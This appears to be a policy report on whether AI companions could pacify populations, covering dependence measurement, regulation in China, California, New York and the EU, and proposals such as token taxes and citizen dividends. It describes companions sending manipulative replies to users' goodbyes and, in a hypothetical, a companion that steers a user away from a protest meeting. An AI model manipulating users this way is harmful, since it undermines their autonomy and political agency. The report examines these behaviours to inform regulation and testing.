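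OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in the company's own test in August, 96.1 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies to difficult simulated users complied with OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance. The previous model had scored 98.9 per cent, so the share of replies that broke the rules rose from 1.1 to 3.9 per cent. OpenAI calls the two models largely comparable on this measure, and it saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users.

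These results are not comparable with ImpactBench's. OpenAI counts a reply as a failure if it breaks the company's own policies on unhealthy dependence, while ImpactBench can mark down a whole conversation because the chatbot used a pet name. A company that chooses its own test can also choose how strict the test is. Simulated users cannot become dependent, so all these scores measure how a product behaves, not how it affects real people.

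### Users

Researchers could test whether wanting outlasts liking by asking the same people every month how much they enjoy their companion and how hard they would find it to stop. The best measurement so far comes from the British trial in which warm models produced this pattern in about one extra person in 23. It is too early to call the pattern an addiction. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that a review of 12 studies found they did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

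Hours of use are a poor substitute for these questions, because a person can spend all day with a chatbot for work. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants' accounts of their behaviour did not match some existing measures of dependence, especially those based on time. Few of the participants used chatbots for companionship.

Survey results also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8 per cent of chatbot users chose companionship as their main reason for using one, but 51 per cent used terms such as "friend" or "companion" when they described the relationship in their own words. A survey that changed its wording from one year to the next could therefore show a large increase in companionship even if nothing else had changed.

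Companies can look for dependence in their logs. Sharma and colleagues had an AI model grade conversations for dependence on a four-step scale. Habitual checking counted as mild, and a user who wrote "I can't get through my day without you" would count as severe. Among conversations that users had left feedback on, they also found that the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be changes in the models or in who leaves feedback.

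Public posts might give outsiders an earlier warning. According to *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026), a summary of an analysis of 137,154 Reddit posts, signs of emotional dependence began to rise almost as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o. The researchers think their monitoring system could have detected the trend months before it became a public issue. But they tested the system with hindsight, and people who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are not typical users.

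Time diaries can show whether people spend less time together, but they would need a separate category for AI companions to show whether that time went to them. If chatbot use and loneliness both rise, the rise could have begun with either. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on an app maker's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness also predicted chatbot use.

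### Indexes of human influence

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, proposes an index of how much influence people keep over their culture. It combines four parts, including the share of widely consumed works that people made and the share of social time that people spend with one another:

participation index = time with people ÷ (time with people + time with AI)

Someone who spends ten hours a week with people and one with a chatbot scores 0.91. If both figures halve, the score stays the same, although the person has lost five hours of company. Someone who keeps all ten hours with people but raises chatbot time to five drops to 0.67 without losing any company. The index is therefore useful only alongside the hours.

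Sahoo has not collected data for the index. He suggests that regulators hold a review whenever one of its parts falls by more than a set number of points within 12 months. This rule could miss a slow decline, which pacification might well cause. If regulators set the number at 5, a part could fall by 4 points a year for a decade, or 40 points in total, without leading to a review.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a broader scale, from 0 (humans have no meaningful influence over civilisation's direction) to 1 (they have strong influence). The scale does not specify how that influence is divided among people, so a country where a few owners of AI companies made every decision might score high even though most of its population had lost their influence.

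### Public life and the state

No published study compares the political activity of heavy users of AI companions with that of similar light users. National totals cannot replace that comparison, because they also change for other reasons. Union membership among American employees fell from 20 per cent in 1983 to about 10 per cent in 2024, mostly before companion chatbots existed. Strikes also become rarer when fewer people have jobs, however angry people are.

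Voter turnout is easy to count, but it may change late or not at all. In Italy, Berlusconi's television channels reduced membership of associations without lowering turnout. Membership of clubs, unions and parties would therefore be a better warning sign, especially among people who have recently lost their jobs.

The basic measure of people's bargaining power with a state is how much of its revenue depends on their work. Taxes on personal income and social security contributions supply roughly half of tax revenue in the average OECD country. That share can fall even if workers are still needed. In Ireland, for example, corporate tax makes up more than a quarter of tax revenue, largely because American multinationals book their profits there.

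Governments in the European Union spend about four times as much on education as on recreation, culture and religion, the category in official accounts closest to entertainment. A sharp fall in that ratio would be a reason to look further. A steady ratio would not rule out pacification, because states can also fund entertainment outside the ordinary budget, as Saudi Arabia does when it buys games companies through its sovereign wealth fund. Commercial products could also pacify people as a side effect, at no cost to the state.

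Censorship is easier to observe. Volunteers for the Open Observatory of Network Interference run software that checks which websites their internet providers block. The project's test lists label sites by subject, including political criticism and gaming, so researchers could track whether a government blocks political criticism but leaves gaming sites open. China blocks the *New York Times* while its citizens have a huge choice of domestic video and games. But it also limits how long minors may play, which a government trying to pacify young people would be unlikely to do. A platform may also stay open for unrelated reasons, as TikTok did in Nepal because it had registered in time.

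### A town where three things change

An example with invented numbers shows how to separate pacification from poverty and ageing. In a town of 10,000 adults, an insurer replaces most of its staff with AI. Between two elections four years apart, the government cuts benefits for 3,000 people, daily use of AI companions rises from almost nothing to 30 per cent, and turnout falls from 60 to 56 per cent.

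At the second election, 45 per cent of daily companion users vote, compared with 60 per cent of everyone else. It would be easy to conclude that companions lower turnout by 15 points. Following the same people from one election to the next gives a different answer:

| Group | People | Daily users | Turnout before, users and others alike | Turnout after, daily users | Turnout after, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
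| Benefits cut | 3,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 38% | 42% |
| No cut, under 80 | 6,000 | 900 | 65% | 61% | 65% |
| No cut, 80 or over | 1,000 | 100 | 60% | 50% | 54% |

Within each group the gap is only 4 points. The overall gap is much larger because two thirds of the daily users had their benefits cut, and people in that group already voted less. The town lost 420 votes. The benefit cut accounts for 240 of them (8 points among 3,000 people), ageing accounts for 60 (6 points among the 1,000 oldest), and companions might account for the other 120 (4 points among 3,000 users).

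Even those 120 votes could have another cause. Some people may have become depressed after losing their jobs, then stopped voting and started talking to a chatbot. The council could rule this out by giving free companions to a randomly chosen half of those who applied, since depression would then be about equally common in both halves. It would need about 2,400 people in each half for a good chance of detecting a 4-point difference, and many more if some people never used the companion they were given or some of those who missed out bought one.

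Researchers would also have to ask people whether they still wanted the cut reversed, and count petitions and meetings as well as votes. If the town had been pacified, companion users would want the cut reversed as much as other residents did, but would do less to reverse it.

### Missing data and late signs

No company or public agency regularly publishes figures on training targets, on how hard it is to leave a companion, on how much users want to use companions compared with how much they like using them, or on political activity by level of companion use. The missing data on political activity matter most, because researchers could use them to test directly whether companions make people less politically active. Collecting them would mean linking a company's usage records to electoral registers or membership lists. That would need users' consent and strong protection against misuse, since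 a government could use the linked records to identify people who still protest.

Labour's share of revenue would fall too late to serve as a warning, because by then people would have lost their jobs and, with them, the power to strike. *Position* therefore argues that governments should pass taxes on AI use before they lose their incentive to do so. Voter turnout figures also come late, because elections are years apart.

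Satisfaction surveys could mislead at any stage because, as Sahoo argues, people may not experience a gradual loss of influence as a loss.

Comparing users with non-users will also become harder as companions spread. Daily users are still a small minority, so researchers can find plenty of similar people who rarely or never use a companion. If nearly everyone had one, the few people without one would probably be unusual in other ways.

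## Laws and proposals, and what is known of their effects

China's limits on how long children may play online games are the best-studied government attempt to curb the use of an entertainment product. From November 2019, people under 18 could play for up to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and not at all between 10 pm and 8 am. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 pm, on Fridays, weekends and public holidays only. Game companies must check players' identity numbers and log children out when their time is up.

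### What China's gaming limits did

In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the 2019 limit using records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play in China over the 22 weeks around the start of the limit. They came from about 2.4 billion player profiles, more than China's population because one person can have many. The researchers counted play as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on six days of the week.

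Heavy play rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.88 per cent of weekly profiles, far less than the doubling that the team had set in advance as the smallest meaningful change. Several countries without such a limit, including Belgium, Russia and Sweden, saw larger rises in the same weeks. A separate analysis that followed 10,000 profiles over time found no reduction either. The stricter rule of 2021 did not seem to help. Heavy play rose from 0.44 per cent in the 11 weeks before it to 0.59 per cent in the 11 weeks after, and average play rose from 1.29 to 1.51 hours a week.

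However, the records did not include players' ages. The Chinese games company Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4 per cent of the time spent on its games in September 2020. If minors' share of heavy play in the Unity records was similar, a rule that stopped every child from playing heavily would have lowered the overall figure from 0.77 to about 0.72 per cent, a smaller change than the ordinary variation from week to week. The study is therefore good evidence that the limits did not reduce heavy gaming in China as a whole, but weak evidence about children. Unity's customers are also mostly small developers, who may find it hard to check ages, and children may have moved to their games from those of large companies that obeyed the rule.

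Studies that did record age found that minors gamed less after the 2021 rule. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) used a national survey to compare minors with slightly older people, whom the rule did not cover. Minors' gaming and internet use fell sharply relative to the older group's. An earlier version of the paper put the fall in internet use at 56 minutes a day, although about a third of minors reportedly got round the checks with a parent's account. *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,715 children with an average age of nearly 11, who reported playing for 44 minutes a day after the rule, down from 60. Some may have understated their gaming because their answers could show that they had broken a rule.

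The stricter limit probably reduced children's gaming, though by less than its text implies. The benefits to children are less clear. In *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, a study of app data, Wang found that the use of social media and e-books rose as gaming fell. Wang also found no clear increase in study time, no improvement in exam results and some signs of worse mental well-being. The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022) reports that the country's main gaming association had declared underage gaming addiction "basically resolved", but that is little evidence of what children were doing instead.

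None of these studies measured political interest, and schoolchildren are a poor model for adults without work. The closest evidence on adults is an estimate by Barwick and colleagues, which Wang cites, that capping college students at three hours a week would modestly raise their starting pay.

### China's rules on companions

In April 2026 five Chinese agencies issued national rules for AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking and offer continuing emotional interaction. They protect adults as well as children. Customer service bots, work assistants and study tools are exempt unless they also offer this kind of interaction.

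Article 10 of China's interim measures on human-like interactive AI services, which the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa has translated in full into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), forbids providers to make it a goal of their service to replace users' social contacts, control them psychologically or get them addicted. Article 8 forbids them to indulge users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them. That would outlaw the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found on five popular apps. Users must also get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion.

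Providers must submit a safety assessment before they launch a companion, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check for the assessment. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), fines under the rules themselves reach 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. An order to stop the service would affect a large company far more than a fine this small. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* criticises the assessment for covering hours of use without scoring emotional dependence separately.

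The largest companies went further than the rules required. Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, and Qwen, with about 166 million, shut down user-created characters with only ten days' notice. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so on 30 June. Some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives, and others were angry at losing a companion they had talked to every day for two years. Some parents were relieved. But smaller apps kept running, and Doubao's owner, ByteDance, directed its users to Maoxiang, another of its companion apps. If most users moved to other apps, the rules may have changed where people talk to companions more than how much they do so. It is too early for a study of whether dependence fell.

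Under these rules, the state can restrain companions and also benefit from them. The article that forbids emotional dependence also forbids content that incites subversion, spreads rumours or stirs up confrontation between groups. Another article encourages companies to develop companionship for the elderly. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026), from the state magazine *Beijing Review*, opens with a contented 78-year-old retired teacher whose smart speaker is always patient with her. A Chinese company can therefore offer a companion that comforts a laid-off driver, but it takes a serious risk if the companion helps the driver organise a protest.

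Even so, pacification is not the best explanation for the rules as a whole, because a government that wanted companions to absorb its citizens would be unlikely to require break reminders and an easy exit. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted of the draft that China was moving beyond its earlier focus on controlling content to address psychological harms such as addiction. China seems to want companions that are both less addictive and politically harmless, and making them politically harmless could help keep people quiet even if they also become less addictive.

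### California, New York and the courts

American laws on companions require much less. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Operators must also take measures to avoid showing sexually explicit material to users they know are minors, and must remind these users every three hours to take a break. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage people to use a companion more, but legislators removed this restriction before passing the bill. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

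New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users of every age, at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Reminders of this kind are unlikely to reduce dependence much. The participants in the British trial of warm and cold chatbots knew they were talking to an AI, and the warm versions still made them more likely to want AI companionship in future. Laws that take effect in Oregon and Washington in January 2027 go further, but only for minors, by restricting reward loops and messages in which a companion acts as if the user were abandoning it. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the safety of their companions. Nearly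 a year later, Just Security found that the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

Lawsuits and data protection law have had more visible effects on the two best-known companion apps. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to under-18s in November 2025, after parents sued over the deaths of teenagers, though it still serves adults. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that the company settled five lawsuits by families in January 2026.

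In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of the AI companion Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, mainly because of the risks to children. At about the same time, Luka removed erotic conversations from the app, and many users grieved as if they had lost a partner. Luka restored the feature for existing customers within weeks. In 2025 the authority fined Luka five million euros for failings that included weak age checks and the lack of a proper legal basis for using people's data. Neither measure penalised Luka for making adults dependent on Replika, which remains in business.

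### The European Union

According to Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, the European Union had no law specifically about AI companions in May 2026. Several general laws may cover them. The most far-reaching is Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this changes their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "social or economic situation". Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

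Because the ban refers to people's economic situation, it could protect someone who has lost a job and relies on an AI companion for company. But to enforce it, a regulator would have to show that a shift towards dependence like the one in the British trial was serious enough to count as significant harm, and that the companion's design had caused it.

The Digital Services Act applies to online platforms such as social media and video apps. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised feed broke this law. The case is relevant to pacification because it concerns harm to adults as well as children. The Commission has not made a final decision, and TikTok can respond before it does. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on children cover addictive behaviour and some AI features, according to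 a document published by the European Parliament (2026). A proposal on consumer protection, the Digital Fairness Act, was due in December 2026, and Telos' *Protecting children's minds* expects parliamentary work on it to run through 2027.

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents it mainly as a limit on children under 15 opening social media accounts on their own, but Article 14 concerns AI. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that companions and general chatbots accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and could not reuse what a child had told them in earlier conversations unless safety required it. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors,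 according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

The memory rule is easy to check and would remove much of what makes a companion seem to know its user. The rule on dependency is much harder to apply, because chatbot replies that comfort a lonely teenager one day may keep the teenager from making friends if they continue every night for a year. Roeingh notes that the article does not expressly cover how companies train their models, so a company might follow it while still rewarding its model for return visits. China's ban on making addiction a goal comes closer to addressing that problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports the proposal but calls for its protections to be clearly defined and independently verified.

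LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* describes strict enforcement, with independent audits of new products, investigations that end within 90 days and fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide revenue. None of this applies yet, because the European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on the text. Age checks may also be easy to evade, as teenagers have shown since Australia banned younger users from social media. The European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* reports that its members called in 2025 for a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent.

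| Rule | Whom it protects | Main duty relevant to dependence | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's companion rules | Everyone, minors more strictly | Do not aim to replace social contact or cause addiction | Up to 200,000 yuan, or an order to stop the service | In force since July 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Everyone, minors more strictly | Remind known minors to take breaks | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | In force since January 2026 |
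| New York's companion law | Everyone | Remind users that the companion is not human | Up to $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Everyone | Do not manipulate people or exploit their vulnerability in harmful ways | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | In force since February 2025 |
| EU KIDS Act | Under-18s | Do not simulate relationships likely to create dependency | Up to 6% of revenue | Proposed in September 2026 |

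### A companion that obeys every rule

Suppose a companion tells the laid-off driver that it is an AI, suggests a break every two hours and says goodbye when asked. It never mentions self-harm and has passed its safety assessment. When the driver mentions Thursday's protest meeting, it suggests a film instead. None of the duties above clearly forbids this. The AI Act might, but only if missing a meeting counts as significant harm.

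The gap exists because legislators wrote these rules to prevent suicides, sexual content for children and unhealthy attachment, which are harms to individual users that parents and doctors can observe. Pacification would harm a population, mostly of adults, and might leave no single user with anything to complain about. A rule against dependence would help a little, since people who can stop using a companion have more time for other things, but a companion could still keep people at home without making them dependent.

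A law could forbid companies to train or instruct a companion to discourage lawful political activity. Inspectors could test for this much as De Freitas and colleagues tested companions' replies to goodbyes. Simulated users would mention a strike, a petition or an election, and inspectors would compare the replies with those given to a user who mentions a concert. A drawback is that the government would decide what counts as discouragement, and a government that benefits from political inactivity may not enforce the rule against a companion that encourages it.

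### Limits on adults

Adults may reasonably object that how they spend their evenings is none of the state's business. Someone who talks to a companion for four hours a night may be housebound, recently widowed or simply happy with it. Officials who called this dependence would be overriding the person's judgement of their own life. The users in China who lost their characters suffered from the loss, and no one asked whether their attachment was harming them.

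This is a good argument against capping adults' hours and against closing companions at short notice. It is much weaker against rules on design. Requiring a companion to stop when the user says goodbye respects that person's choice better than allowing messages that beg them to stay. A right to take one's data elsewhere, or to keep an old version of a character for some months after an update, also respects users' choices.

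Limits that people set for themselves also avoid most of the objection. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave people a tool for limiting their own future use of social media and other tempting apps. It reduced use by about 16 per cent, although people could set any limit they liked or none. The economists estimated that self-control problems account for about 31 per cent of social media use. A law could require every companion to offer such a tool and make the limits hard to undo late at night. It would not help people who do not want to use less, but they have the strongest claim to be left alone.

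### Taxes on AI use

When nobody needs people's work, they lose their wages and their influence over rulers. Rules on AI companions cannot restore either. Other proposals are meant to give people a secure share of the income from AI, or another way to make rulers listen.

One proposal is a token tax. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge per million tokens. A government could charge a fixed amount per token or take a share of the revenue. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested to the news site Axios that perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue from AI models could go to the government for redistribution.

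At that rate the tax would not replace many wages. If AI companies earned $1 trillion a year from their models in the United States, it would raise $30 billion, or about $88 a year for each of 340 million people. Paying each person $1,000 a month would cost about $4 trillion a year. To fund that, the rate would have to rise enormously, or the tax would have to apply to the profits of all firms that replace workers with AI.

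A fixed charge per token would become harsher as AI became cheaper. A charge of one dollar per million tokens would add 10 per cent to a price of ten dollars but double a price of one dollar. Companies could also reduce the tax they owe by designing models that use fewer tokens or by running models in another country. Unless the law distinguished between uses, the tax would apply equally to a hospital's search for a drug and to conversation with an AI companion.

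The main difficulty for bargaining power, though, is that a state living on token taxes would be in much the same position as an oil state. The tax would pay for a basic income but would not restore the incentive that Drago and Laine fear governments will lose. Passing it early, while voters can still insist on how the money is spent, would be sensible, but a later government could change the law.

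### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has tried to make such a payment last. Since 1976 its constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund and has forbidden it to spend the principal. Since 1982 nearly everyone who has lived in the state for a full calendar year has received an annual dividend from the fund's earnings, whether or not they work. The fund holds roughly $80 billion, or almost $110,000 per resident.

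Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in a 2022 study that the annual payment to residents from Alaska's Permanent Fund had no effect on the share of people with jobs, though it raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. The payment also gives many voters a reason to defend it. In 1999, 83 per cent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on the state government.

They still could not protect the full amount. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and each resident got $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature had to approve the dividend annually, like other spending. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 on a promise to pay it in full, but the legislature continued to pay less. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, less than a third of what the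 old formula would have given.

The fund's principal survived because the constitution protected it. Only ordinary law protected the dividend, and the government cut it when it needed the money, even though nearly every voter received it. A country that created an AI dividend could put the payment itself in the constitution. That would make cuts harder, though a ruler who no longer feared the population might ignore the constitution.

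Alaska's payment is also far too small to live on. A fund that earns 4 per cent a year above inflation needs $300,000 per person to pay everyone $12,000 a year indefinitely. Norway's oil fund holds about that much per Norwegian. The United States would need around $100 trillion, more than all its listed companies were worth in 2025. A fund that large is conceivable only if AI makes the economy much larger, or if the public acquires a large share of the AI companies before their value rises.

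### Shares that people own themselves

Instead of a state fund, each citizen could own shares directly. The shares would be their legal property and perhaps give them a vote at company meetings, so a government could not reduce their income simply by passing a smaller budget. But they might sell their shares. In 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many were poor and did not know what the vouchers would be worth, so they sold them cheaply, and a small group of investors ended up with much of the country's industry.

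A ban on selling shares would prevent this. One critic of the permanent-underclass scenario suggested such a ban for claims on resources in space. But people could not then use their main asset in an emergency, and lenders would look for ways round the ban. Millions of small shareholders would also find it hard to act together against a few large ones. Shared ownership protects people's income better than their influence, unless they also have an organisation that votes on their behalf and answers to them.

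### Access to capable AI

Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that people might receive a share of an advanced model's computing power instead of money, which they could use, sell or give away. Drago and Laine also want powerful AI to be widely available, and they favour tools that make people more productive over systems that replace them. With a capable assistant, someone who has lost a job might start a business, or contest a benefit decision without paying a lawyer.

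Equal access to AI works only while a person adds something to the AI. A bookkeeper who gets an excellent AI accountant gains little if every former client has the same one, because the clients no longer need the bookkeeper. Equal access also doesn't give people equal power. If each citizen can run one copy of a model and a company can run a million, the company can outbid, outargue or outlitigate almost any individual. If people sell their share of computing power to live on, it is a dividend in another form and has all the difficulties of Alaska's dividend.

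Letting people download models may be more useful as protection against lock-in. If people could run a companion on their own computer, no company could change its personality, raise the price or close it at ten days' notice. The software would also not need to report how long they used it. But it is hard to stop others from using downloaded models for fraud or cyberattacks, so governments may not allow downloads of the most capable ones.

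### AI that helps people take part

A final group of proposals would use AI to help people make demands. Since 2015, Taiwan has used the online tool Polis to find agreement among thousands of participants, including on how to regulate Uber. People vote on one another's short statements, and the software groups those who vote alike and highlights what the groups have in common. Participants cannot reply to statements, which removes much of the reward for insults.

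Newer systems write the proposals themselves. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model read the opinions of small groups in Britain and draft statements that everyone in the group might accept. Participants criticised the drafts, and the model revised them. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. An AI companion that talks to someone every evening could invite them to join such a discussion.

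But people can take part in a consultation without gaining any power. Taiwan's government did not have to follow the results of its online discussions, and officials anywhere can hold a consultation and then do what they had already planned. Under Pettit's test, people still need a real chance of changing the decision.

Whether a public discussion changes the law depends on what happens after it. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens, recruited by a polling company to reflect the population, discussed the country's abortion ban in 2016 and 2017 and recommended lifting it. Parliament then put the question to a referendum, and 66 per cent voted for the change in 2018. AI could make assemblies like this cheaper and larger. But the Irish government acted after the vote because the constitution had changed, and a better discussion tool would not have been enough to make it act.
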